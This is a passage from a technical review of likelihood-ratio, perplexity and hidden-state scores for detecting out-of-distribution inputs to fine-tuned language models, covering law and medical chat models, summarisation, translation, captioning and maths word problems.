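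The detectors' results differ because perplexity depends on every word, while a classifier mostly ignores whatever is irrelevant to its classes. A change of vocabulary or style therefore raises perplexity, but a new topic in a familiar style may not. The classifier remains confident if its classes still apply to the new texts, and it is often right. The SST-2 classifier was correct on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of its own test sentences, so rejecting those reviews as foreign would have gained nothing. The two detectors measure partly different things, and which is better depends on whether the developer wants to reject unfamiliar text or text that the classifier cannot handle.

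Neither detector was good at detecting very small changes in meaning. In one test, people had edited film reviews just enough to turn praise into complaint or the reverse. On these reviews, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence had one of 0.637. Even a simple classifier with access to examples of the edited reviews reached only 0.775.

The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues partly agree with this picture. On CLINC150, where the out-of-distribution requests resemble the familiar ones in style, raw likelihood is weak and the method that uses class labels is clearly ahead. On SNIPS, the out-of-distribution requests belong to two classes missing from the training data, which is a semantic shift by Arora and colleagues' definition. Yet the likelihood ratio scored 0.993 there without labels, while the method with labels scored 0.978. So the weakness of perplexity on new classes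 does not extend to every score based on likelihoods.

Part of the improvement comes from the larger language model, since raw likelihood from Llama-2-7B already reached 0.912 on SNIPS. The choice of foreign classes may also contribute, because requests about weather and restaurants use distinctive vocabulary. The news categories on which perplexity did poorly would be a harder test for the ratio.

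## Law and medical models asked general questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the four scores on questions that a fine-tuned model answers. In the first version of their work, they used only maths models, two sizes of MetaMath, and the conditional score $S_{a\mid q}$ usually had the highest AUROC. For the published version, they added two 7-billion-parameter models, law-chat and medicine-chat, and used the same three sets of out-of-distribution questions for all the models. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia articles, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, and PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks. The conditional score failed on both new models, and Zhang and colleagues changed their recommendation.

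### The models and their questions

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) developed both models in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They found that further training on raw text from a domain gives a language model knowledge of that domain but can make it worse at answering questions. After such training on biomedical text, the average score of the general model LLaMA-7B on biomedical tasks fell from 44.2 to 41.7. They then added exercises to each text, using a program that builds them from the text. For example, the title becomes the answer to a request for a summary, and two sentences joined by "Therefore" become a question about whether the first implies the second. Training on the texts with these exercises, mixed with some general instructions, raised the average score to 47.3.

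The medical texts were abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the legal texts were US court opinions. For the in-distribution questions, Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that closely match these sources but are not the fine-tuning data.

CaseHOLD, the legal dataset, consists of passages of dense legal prose from court opinions, each a paragraph often more than a hundred words long. Each passage cites an earlier case but leaves out the holding, which is the court's statement of what that case decided. The task is to supply the holding as a clause or a sentence, such as "holding that police may search a parked car without a warrant" (an invented example).

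PubMedQA's questions are mostly the titles of research papers, or close to them. An invented example is "Does daily aspirin reduce the risk of a second stroke?" Each question is one sentence, and the dataset also supplies the paper's abstract without its conclusion, for a couple of hundred more words. The expected answer is yes, no or maybe, although a chat model may well write more. The results tables do not show whether the abstract counted as part of the question, which would make the question much longer. The foreign questions are usually a single line.

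The label "foreign" is less certain here than it was for the maths model. Cheng and colleagues mixed their legal and medical texts with general instructions in a one-to-one ratio. Some of those instructions came from data built on FLAN, a large collection of public datasets that includes all three foreign sets (SQuAD, BoolQ and PIQA). If the chat models were trained on the same mix, they may have seen questions from these sets during fine-tuning, even though the questions are not about law or medicine.

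The right base model is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B in their main experiments, but the names law-chat and medicine-chat suggest that these two models started from one already trained for conversation. If so, that conversational model belongs in the numerator of the ratio. If plain Llama 2 were used instead, the scores would also reflect the effects of conversation training.

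### Opposite winners in law and medicine

These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues reported for the four scores:

| Model and foreign set | $S_q$ | $S_a$ | $S_{q,a}$ | $S_{a\mid q}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.2463 | 0.9082 | 0.2048 | 0.3915 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.3869 | 0.8878 | 0.2692 | 0.1307 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.9241 | 0.9917 | 0.8539 | 0.0045 |
| Medicine, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.9024 | 0.7939 | 0.8967 | 0.5756 |
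| Medicine, BoolQ | 0.9266 | 0.8009 | 0.9066 | 0.3515 |
| Medicine, PIQA | 0.9998 | 0.8606 | 0.9995 | 0.2471 |

On the law model, the answer score $S_a$ is clearly the best. The conditional score ranks all three foreign sets backwards, and $S_q$ works only on PIQA. On the medical model, $S_q$ has the highest AUROC on all three sets. The conditional score is weak on SQuAD 2.0 and ranks the other two sets backwards.

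The joint score combines the question score and the conditional score, but in most rows it is close to the question score. On the medical model the two never differ by more than 0.02, even though the conditional score tends to rank items in the opposite order. The log ratio of the question must therefore vary much more from item to item than that of the answer. Adding the answer's tokens brings little benefit in these tests, and on the law model it lowers the AUROC every time.

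On the medical model, $S_q$ has higher AUROCs than $S_a$, but $S_a$ does better on other measures for SQuAD and BoolQ. A cautious developer might choose a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-distribution questions. At that threshold, $S_q$ wrongly flags 43.0% of the medical questions when tested against SQuAD and 39.8% when tested against BoolQ, while $S_a$ wrongly flags 36.6% and 38.0%. AUPR, which seems to treat in-distribution questions as the positive class in these experiments, is also higher for $S_a$ on both sets (0.648 against 0.273 on SQuAD, and 0.706 against 0.591 on BoolQ). $S_q$ does better on every measure only on PIQA, where it wrongly flags no medical questions at the 95% threshold.

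This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds. With $S_a$, a little over 60% of the medical questions score below the threshold that 95% of SQuAD questions exceed. The rest score in the same range as the foreign questions, or above many of them, which lowers the AUROC. These may be the questions that medicine-chat answered with only "yes" or "no", since two models can differ little on a one-word answer, but this would need checking.

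### How the recommended score changed

In April 2024, when they had results only from the maths models, Zhang and colleagues wrote that $S_{a\mid q}$ consistently outperformed the other scores and that all its AUROCs exceeded 0.5. Its AUROC did exceed 0.5 in all 12 maths pairings, which combine two sizes of MetaMath, two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, with school word problems, and MATH, with competition problems) and three foreign sets. Zhang and colleagues suggested that an ordinary answer to an ordinary question should be more likely under a general model than under one specialised in maths. The same reasoning should apply to a law model, but $S_{a\mid q}$ failed in that case.

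In the published version, they named $S_a$ as the best score and again said that all its AUROCs exceeded 0.5. This is true of every 7-billion-parameter model, but not of the larger MetaMath, whose AUROC is 0.4958 for GSM8K against SQuAD 2.0. This shortfall is trivial, but exceeding 0.5 only requires doing better than guessing. All four pairings of GSM8K with SQuAD or BoolQ give $S_a$ an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

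The six new pairings bring the total to 18. Counting across all of them gives:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Pairings below 0.5 | Pairings where it is highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $S_q$ | 0.523 | 0.0519 | 10 | 3 |
| $S_a$ | 0.748 | 0.4958 | 1 | 3 |
| $S_{q,a}$ | 0.694 | 0.2048 | 5 | 2, and 1 tie |
| $S_{a\mid q}$ | 0.626 | 0.0045 | 5 | 9, and 1 tie |

$S_{a\mid q}$ still has the most wins. It beats $S_a$ in all 12 maths pairings and loses to it in all six others, so the new recommendation of $S_a$ is based entirely on the law and medical models. However, $S_a$ reverses the ranking least often of the four scores, and in its one failure it performs at about chance level rather than consistently ranking questions the wrong way round. That is a good reason to prefer it when a developer has no out-of-distribution questions to test with.

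Two thirds of the pairings involve maths, so maths has the most weight in the means. If maths, law and medicine count equally, the means become 0.63 for $S_q$, 0.81 for $S_a$, 0.69 for $S_{q,a}$ and 0.45 for $S_{a\mid q}$. The lead of $S_a$ grows, and $S_{a\mid q}$ drops to last place.

A developer who picks the best score in one domain may find that it does poorly in another. $S_{a\mid q}$ is the best score on maths but averages 0.18 on the law model. $S_q$ is the best on medicine but averages 0.52 on law and 0.42 on maths. $S_a$, the best on law, does tolerably well elsewhere, with 0.82 on medicine and 0.69 on maths.

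Still, Zhang and colleagues chose $S_a$ after seeing all 18 results, which come from three families of models and the same three foreign sets. Their first recommendation was based on 12 pairings and failed on the next model they tried. Cheng and colleagues also trained a finance model with the same recipe, and it would be convenient for testing whether the second recommendation holds in a new domain.

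### Refusing a question or passing it on

Zhang and colleagues propose that when a question scores as foreign, the system can either refuse to answer it or send it to the general model. They present the second option as a way to build a system that answers both general and specialised questions well, and their abstract mentions improving specialised models on general questions. But their experiments measure only how well the scores rank questions. They did not test either option by counting how many answers a system gets right with and without the detector.

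The difference matters because the same detector can wrongly flag many legal questions in one use and very few in another. If law-chat receives 1,000 questions, of which 900 are legal and 100 resemble BoolQ, the threshold at which $S_a$ catches 95 of the 100 foreign questions also flags 47.5% of the legal ones, or about 428. More than four in five of the flagged questions are then legal. A system that refused all flagged questions would turn away nearly half of the legal ones, which few users would accept. With PIQA in place of BoolQ, it would turn away only about seven of the 900.

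If the system passes the flagged questions on instead, the loss depends on how much better the specialised model is. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the general LLaMA-7B scored 32.9 on CaseHOLD and the law version scored 35.1. If that gap applied here, sending 428 legal questions to the wrong model would result in about nine fewer correct answers.

The gain might be just as small. Cheng and colleagues found that training on their reading exercises, even without the general instructions, made the models better than LLaMA-7B on most types of general task. A law model trained this way may answer a general question as well as the general model does, and then neither refusing the question nor passing it on helps. The case for a detector is stronger with MetaMath, which gave some plainly useless replies to general questions. Comparing the accuracy of the specialised model alone, the general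 model alone and the combined system on the same mixture of questions would show how large the gain is.

Because $S_a$ needs a finished answer, every question passed on also requires generating two answers. $S_q$ would avoid this, but it ranks SQuAD and BoolQ backwards on the law model.

### A likelihood ratio that refuses answers

A related method comes closer to a working system for refusal. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject even when a user tries to trick it. A general model $L$ writes an answer $a$ to the question $q$. A second, small model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, then checks it. The system accepts an answer of $N$ tokens if

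$$\log \frac{L(a\mid q)}{G(a)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise it tries again, and after $T$ failed attempts it abstains.

The small model never sees the question. This is the same omission as in $S_a$, and Emde and colleagues make it for a reason that does not come up in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A user can manipulate the question to make a forbidden answer likely under $L$, but cannot change $G(a)$. The rule therefore yields a guarantee. An accepted answer satisfies $L(a\mid q) \le e^{kN} G(a)$, and the system has at most $T$ chances to produce it, so its probability of giving any particular answer is at most

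$$T\, e^{kN}\, G(a),$$

whatever the user types. If the small model finds an off-topic answer extremely unlikely, then so must the whole system. The guarantee covers each individual text and not the total probability of saying something off-topic, because nobody can list all the forbidden texts and add up their bounds.

The threshold grows with the length of the answer because length affects the total log ratio. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the log ratio is 0.69 per token for a permitted answer and 2.30 for a forbidden one, so a fixed threshold on the total could reject a long permitted answer and accept a short forbidden one.

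Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical question answering, and report tight bounds with little unnecessary refusal. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' ratio, the method needs an extra model trained from scratch on the domain. It also evaluates the answer rather than the question, so if the chatbot gives a harmless on-topic reply to a question outside the domain, the system will accept it.

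### How recent systems choose between specialised models

Among systems that choose between several specialised models, the nearest relative of the likelihood ratio is an older method called Branch–Train–Merge, which *FlexOlmo* (2025) includes as a baseline. It computes how well each specialised model predicts the user's text, turns these losses into weights, and combines the models' predictions token by token according to the weights. With only a base model and one fine-tuned model, losses summed over tokens and no rescaling, the weight of the base model is

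$$w = \frac{p_\theta(q)}{p_\theta(q) + p_{\theta'}(q)} = \frac{S_q}{1+S_q}.$$

This rises with $S_q$, so it ranks questions in the same order. Applied to law-chat, it would have the same AUROC on SQuAD, 0.2463. In about three out of four pairs, the legal question would get more help from the general model than the foreign question would. Averaging the losses over tokens could change this result, as it did for film reviews.

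*ScoutRoute* (2026) also uses likelihood, but to measure confidence rather than to identify a question's subject. Its router first predicts the subject with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. For common-sense and general-knowledge questions, it then uses the mean log-probability from a single small "scout" model as the measure of confidence. For maths and programming, it uses the model's internal activations instead.

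Other routers don't use likelihood at all. The one in *IR3DE* (2026) uses only the numerical representations of the question's tokens, and each token votes for a specialised model. The survey *Doing More with Less* (2025) describes sending questions to models by subject as straightforward, and reports that one such system reached accuracies between 77% and 97% in health, maths, science and coding.

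The likelihood ratio would have to beat these classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one in their question-answering tests. A classifier that has seen examples of both should easily tell a court opinion from a question about household tasks. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large comparison of routers, suggests that much of the benefit of routers may come from such coarse distinctions, for instance between maths and code. The advantage of the ratio is that it needs no examples from outside the model's domain and no list of subjects.

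Classifiers perform poorly when the wording of a question does not reveal its subject. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports tests of a router that does not use likelihood. The router sent 98.3% of 60 handwritten questions to the right specialised model, but those questions contained obvious clues, such as the word "query" for a database task. It correctly routed only 23% of plain-English questions that called for a query in the database language SPARQL, and 1% of requests for function calls that did not mention a subject.

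An answer score might do better on such questions, because the answer can be recognised as a database query even when the question doesn't look like one. It could also fail badly, since a specialised model may answer every question in its usual format. For example, MetaMath's arithmetical answer about nuclear power plants looks like maths when scored on its own.

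## Summaries, translations and answers scored by their own probability

Developers often train a translation system from scratch, so there is no base model whose probabilities they can divide by. Many such systems also use an encoder–decoder design, in which one network reads the input and another assigns probabilities only to the output. These systems therefore have no question score or joint score. The simplest detector uses only the probability that the model assigns to its own output.

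Corrected for length, this is the output perplexity, $\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(a\mid q)$, where $q$ is the article or sentence that goes in and $a$ is the summary or translation that comes out. A high value counts as a sign of a foreign input. Where a base model does exist, the conditional score of an output with $T$ tokens contains the same quantity:

$$\frac{1}{T}\log S_{a\mid q}=\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(a\mid q)-\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(a\mid q).$$

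Output perplexity uses only the first term of the conditional score, which comes from the fine-tuned model, and omits the base model's term. Suppose two outputs both have a perplexity of 4 under the fine-tuned model, but perplexities of 5 and 20 under the base model. Their conditional log scores per token are then −0.22 and −1.61. The second output is hard to predict in general, perhaps because it contains many names, and only the ratio accounts for that.

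### Summaries of articles from other publishers

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, introduced output perplexity as the natural baseline for this task and found that it performed poorly. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, on XSUM, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They then gave it news from other publishers (CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom) and other kinds of text, such as Reddit stories and the casual dialogues in SAMSum. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the test with the same kind of model. The table gives AUROCs from both tests, with the 2026 results in the last two columns.

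| Foreign documents | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Entropy | AP-OOD (hidden states) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.4165 | 0.5976 | 0.9353 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.5286 | 0.7692 | 0.9441 |
| Reddit | 0.909 | 0.8259 | 0.9342 | 0.9872 |
| SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.7790 | 0.8707 | 0.9889 |
| Mean | 0.712 | 0.6375 | 0.7930 | 0.9639 |

Perplexity works fairly well on stories and dialogues, but it is close to chance on Newsroom in the later test, and it ranks most CNN/Daily Mail pairs in the wrong order in both tests.

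Hofmann and colleagues treat familiar documents as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of foreign documents classified as familiar when 95% of the familiar ones are. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity has an FPR95 of 78%. It therefore detects 22% of the foreign articles at a 5% false alarm rate, more than four times what guessing would detect, even though its AUROC is below 0.5. This is possible only if the foreign articles split into groups. About a fifth have unusually high perplexity, and the rest have higher perplexity than a familiar article in only about a quarter of comparisons.

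An out-of-distribution article can get a low perplexity if the model summarises it with a stock phrase. Ren and colleagues report that the summariser often reduced CNN/Daily Mail articles to "All images are copyrighted", including a story about a man who fled from police into a creek and another about a crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible mark. Ren and colleagues don't give the phrase's probability, so its perplexity may not have been low, but a low value is plausible. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.99 each, the perplexity is 1.6. A sensible summary in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so perplexity would rank it as further out of distribution than the stock phrase.

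Comparing with a base model's probability might make this worse. If the base model assigned the phrase a low probability as a summary, the numerator of $S_{a\mid q}$ would be small, and the article would look even more familiar.

Entropy does better than perplexity on all four sets. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while perplexity uses only the probability of the chosen token. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.6. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, and if 1,000 alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 3.44. The token contributes the same amount to perplexity in both cases.

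### Scores from the model's activations

The hidden-state scores in these tests use the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Ren and colleagues averaged these over the tokens of each text and fitted a normal distribution to the averages from the training data. They measured how far a new text's average was from the distribution's centre, allowing for the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). In a second version, they subtracted the distance to a normal distribution fitted to general web text.

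Subtracting the background distance gives another form of the likelihood ratio, because the Mahalanobis distance is a negative log-likelihood up to a constant and a factor of two. Jie Ren also led the earlier work on likelihood ratios for images. On CNN/Daily Mail, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 with activations from the article, and from 0.944 to 0.958 with activations from the summary.

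AP-OOD changes the averaging step. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each foreign text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to zero, so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD learns a set of directions in activation space. For each direction, it computes an average that gives more weight to tokens pointing that way, then compares the result with the same weighted average over the training texts. When the weights are all equal and there are as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

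It reached a mean AUROC of 0.9639 from the summaries and 0.9891 from the articles. The version that uses the articles can reject a document before the model writes a summary, which output perplexity cannot do.

### Translations and a disagreement between two tests

For translation, both groups trained a model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a shared task for translation systems, and tested it on other news and on specialised texts. The figures are again AUROCs, and those in the last column are based on the activations for the translation.

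| Foreign sentences | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | AP-OOD, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.9134 | 0.9444 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.9127 | 0.9139 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.7305 | 0.7874 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.4513 | 0.5736 |
| News discussions (test set) | 0.494 | 0.7343 | 0.7541 |
| News discussions (development set) | 0.496 | 0.7280 | 0.7565 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.5921 | 0.6455 |
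| Koran | 0.657 | 0.7175 | 0.8150 |
| Mean | 0.459 | 0.7225 | 0.7738 |

On IT texts and subtitles, perplexity ranks only about a third of pairs correctly in the first test but more than nine in ten in the second.

The cause is unclear. The first model trained for 2 million steps and the second for 100,000, so they may differ in how confident they are on unfamiliar sentences. Translation length may also be a cause. Ren and colleagues define perplexity with a full correction for length, but their search for the best translation used only a partial one. If the recorded scores also used the partial correction, short translations would look too familiar, and subtitles tend to be short. Publishing the scores with the translation lengths would allow others to test this.

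Hofmann and colleagues suggest why perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation in their results. A source sentence has few good translations, so a familiar sentence should give low perplexity. An article has many good summaries, and the model has to spread its probability over them even when the article is familiar, so high perplexity is weaker evidence that the input is out-of-distribution.

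Over the same sets, perplexity averaged higher for summarisation (0.71) than for translation (0.46) in 2022, but lower in 2026 (0.64 against 0.72). The number of valid outputs did not change between the two tests, so this argument, though sensible, cannot be the whole explanation.

Even the best detector, AP-OOD, gains little here. Its mean is only 0.05 above that of perplexity, and its FPR95 is 70%, so most foreign sentences would pass at that threshold. Part of the problem is that the label "foreign" fits the law set poorly. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the law set also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training distribution. The law set also had the best translations of any set they tested, so by either measure it is hard to see why a detector should flag it.

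### Captions, where the same kind of score worked

Likelihood scores worked better in image captioning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022) trained six captioning models on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and scored each image by the likelihood of the caption the model generated for it. For eight kinds of out-of-distribution images combined, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for two detectors based on an image classifier.

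However, six of the eight kinds were random noise, cartoon faces or photographs the researchers deliberately corrupted. The other two contained objects missing from the training photographs, such as dolphins. With ORT, one of the two best models, AUROC was 0.985 on noise and 0.986 on cartoon faces, but 0.769 on scenes with unknown objects. Perplexity also did well on the summariser's more distant texts and worse on news from another publisher, so the apparent conflict with summarisation is smaller than the averages suggest.

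Captions for the corrupted photographs were also very bad. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, ORT's captions for ordinary test photographs scored 1.28 and captions made of random words scored 0.06.

| Corruption | CIDEr of ORT's captions | AUROC of caption likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.08 | 0.931 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.16 | 0.924 |
| Cartoon effect | 0.38 | 0.836 |
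| Snowflakes | 0.42 | 0.829 |

Detection improved as the captions got worse. This pattern comes from only four rows, but it suggests that output likelihood detects unfamiliar inputs mainly when they make the model fail. Human raters gave the summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles an average of 0.62 out of 1, nearly as high as the 0.70 for summaries of familiar articles, and perplexity did not detect the CNN/Daily Mail articles.

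The tasks may also differ because a summariser can copy names and phrases from a foreign article, which could keep their probability high, while an image contains few words to copy. Comparing the probabilities of copied and new words in the summaries would show whether copying matters.

Shalev and colleagues also found that nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions were less probable for foreign images than for in-distribution ones, while words such as "a" and "in" had the same average probability for both. A score over the whole caption therefore includes words that don't help identify foreign images.

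Detection also depends on how the model picks its words. These results come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions and looks for the most probable complete one. Drawing each word at random from the ten most probable instead lowered one model's AUROC on cartoon faces from 0.980 to 0.566, because random draws also put improbable words into captions of familiar images. Chatbots usually draw their words at random, so a detector developed with beam search may not work for them.

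### Foreign inputs and wrong outputs

A model can produce a good output from an unfamiliar input or a bad one from a familiar input. Ren and colleagues measured how well each score predicted human ratings of 100 summaries from each of four datasets. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they disagree on every pair. In the table, a positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction, and "distance" is the summary's hidden-state score with the background subtracted.

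| Score | XSUM (familiar) | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity is useful for familiar articles, but less useful as the documents become less familiar. With only 100 summaries, chance moves these figures by about 0.07, so the true value for SAMSum could well be zero. The distance is almost unrelated to quality among familiar articles, but it identifies the datasets on which the model does badly.

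Ren and colleagues combined the scores by converting each to a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. The combined score loses almost nothing on familiar articles and does nearly twice as well as either score alone on CNN/Daily Mail. They then used it for selective generation, where the system shows only outputs predicted to be good. As they raised the share of withheld summaries, the system withheld the Reddit and SAMSum ones first and kept the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail ones until it was withholding about 30% of the total. The two articles with the copyright phrase were among the three CNN/Daily Mail articles with the worst combined scores.

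A simple classifier trained to distinguish the activations for XSUM summaries from those for web text was the best detector of foreign articles, with an AUROC of 0.989 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.958 for the distance. But its scores correlated less with summary quality over all four datasets (0.213, compared with 0.385 for the distance). It correctly marked CNN/Daily Mail articles as foreign, even though many of their summaries were fine.

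Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested only how well scores predict wrong answers. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, to answer questions in a fixed format with one field for a short answer and another for an explanation. Their token log-probability score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the short answer, which is one divided by the answer's perplexity. The score's AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.80 on a test set that came almost entirely from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage. A linear classifier they trained on the model's activations to predict correctness reached 0.88.

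They then applied both scores to six other question sets:

| Question set | Correct answers | AUROC, token log-probability | AUROC, trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 73% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 50% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 60% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| RACE (English exams) | 50% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| RelationExtraction (facts in a passage) | 82% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
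| TextbookQA (school science) | 62% | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The average for the token log-probability is 0.73. Alves and Vermeersch call these sets out-of-domain because they did not train the classifier on them. But they did not fine-tune Gemma on SQuAD either, so we don't know that the six sets are less familiar to Gemma than SQuAD is. The fall from 0.80 to 0.73 therefore shows that the score's usefulness varies between kinds of question, but not how the score behaves on questions unlike the model's training data.

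The choice of tokens made a larger difference. Averaging over everything the model generated, including the formatting and the explanation, lowered the AUROC on the first test set from 0.80 to 0.64. Predictable tokens dilute the score, as the small words in captions do.

An AUROC of 0.73 was also of little use for deciding which answers could skip human review. If 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct, the token log-probability could be used to accept 15.4% of answers on the first test set and 0.3% on the six others, compared with 62.1% and 20.7% for the classifier. The results come from employees of a consultancy that funded the work and did not release its code. They cover one small model, and a larger one might do better.

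The study's accuracies also give a rough estimate of how little detecting foreign questions helps with predicting wrong answers, and vice versa. The model answered 81% of questions correctly on the first test set and 65% on the six others. Suppose the others are all foreign and a system receives equal numbers of both kinds of question. A perfect detector of foreign questions would then predict wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, and a perfect predictor of wrong answers would detect foreign questions with an AUROC of 0.58.

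## Unfamiliar questions within one subject, and comparison with hidden-state scores

The earlier tests gave the maths, law and medical models questions on quite different subjects, such as household tasks. The developer of a maths tutor may also want to know when a pupil asks an unfamiliar kind of maths question. Zhang and colleagues call out-of-distribution data *near* if only the meaning differs from the training data, and *far* if the domain changes as well. Other researchers use the two words more loosely, for smaller and larger differences.

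### Arithmetic problems and other maths

In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 360 problems from MultiArith, a set of primary-school word problems. One problem is to find how many cans a boy collected if he filled five bags on Saturday and five on Sunday, with four cans in each. The expected answer is just a number. They used another 240 MultiArith problems as the in-distribution test questions.

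The far questions came from MATH, a collection of much harder problems in algebra, geometry, counting and probability, number theory and precalculus. The near questions came from five other sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, AddSub, SingleEq and SingleOp. The table gives separate mean AUROCs for the five far sets and the five near sets. "Distance" is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations from its activations on the training problems, and TV Score is the hidden-state score that Wang and colleagues propose.

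| Score | Llama-2-7B, far | Llama-2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Distance, question | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Distance, answer | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

On Llama-2-7B, perplexity detects the far problems fairly well but is only a little better than guessing on the near ones. Its AUROC on the near sets ranges from 0.522 on GSM8K to 0.671 on SingleEq. A threshold that catches 95% of the near problems also flags, on average, 86% of the familiar ones.

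Perplexity does better on the near sets with GPT2-XL than with the larger Llama-2-7B. One possible reason is that Llama-2-7B learned to solve many simple word problems in pretraining, and the 360 examples mainly taught it the answer format. Its confidence on the near problems would then be justified. SingleOp problems need only one arithmetic operation, such as taking 26 bottle caps from 30, so they should be easier than the training problems.

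Wang and colleagues tested the two models before fine-tuning to check that their foreign sets were out-of-distribution. Llama-2-7B solved almost none of the problems, including fewer than 2% of those in SingleOp, and they took this as confirmation. But a model that fails to subtract 26 from 30 may not know what form of answer to give, and low accuracy may also mean only that the problems are hard. The number of near problems that each model solved after fine-tuning would be more informative, because it would show whether the low perplexities were justified.

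The ordinary hidden-state scores were no more reliable than perplexity on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity beat both distances on the far sets, and the distance for the answer ranked most near pairs in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.354 on GSM8K. The distance for the question may be a weak version of the method because it uses activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing. On GPT2-XL, the distance for the question beat perplexity on both far and near questions.

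Wang and colleagues found that output perplexity is poor at detecting new kinds of arithmetic problem with Llama-2-7B. They did not test the likelihood ratio, although they had each model before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether dividing by the base model's probability would help.

### Different questions with the same answer

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the small space of outputs for maths problems. For example, the sum of 1 and 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 are both 4, although the questions belong to different parts of mathematics. They call this overlap "pattern collapse". They counted 71 distinct tokens among 2,395 tokens of answers to number theory problems, compared with 1,065 among 2,500 tokens of translations.

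For the answer score $S_a$, the consequence is exact. It depends only on the text of the answer, so

$$S_a(\text{"4"}) = \frac{p_\theta(\text{"4"})}{p_{\theta'}(\text{"4"})}$$

has the same value whichever question produced the 4. If the model gives the same answers equally often to familiar and foreign questions, the AUROC of $S_a$ must be 0.5, however good the two models are.

Output perplexity and the conditional score $S_{a\mid q}$ can still distinguish the two questions because both depend on the question, but they are computed from only a few tokens. Suppose the model gives the first token of its answer a probability of 0.7 on a familiar two-step problem and 0.9 on a foreign one-step problem. The familiar problem then has the higher perplexity and looks more foreign. With such short answers, the score largely measures how confident the model is in its calculation.

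The argument applies less to a model that writes out its reasoning. MetaMath, for example, explains each step before giving the number, so there are many more tokens where a base model and a fine-tuned model could differ. Wang and colleagues considered this possibility but tested it only with hidden-state distances. They converted the worked solutions supplied with the MATH problems to vectors with a separate sentence model, and treated each of the five subjects in turn as in-distribution.

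AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.924. It was highest when geometry was the familiar subject and the unfamiliar solutions were to counting and probability problems. Swapping the two subjects lowered it to 0.536. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar one-way effect with the likelihoods of photographs and house numbers, so the effect is not specific to likelihood. Wang and colleagues conclude that using worked solutions does not solve the problem. Their test supports this for distances between sentence vectors, but it provides little evidence about the likelihood of a worked solution.

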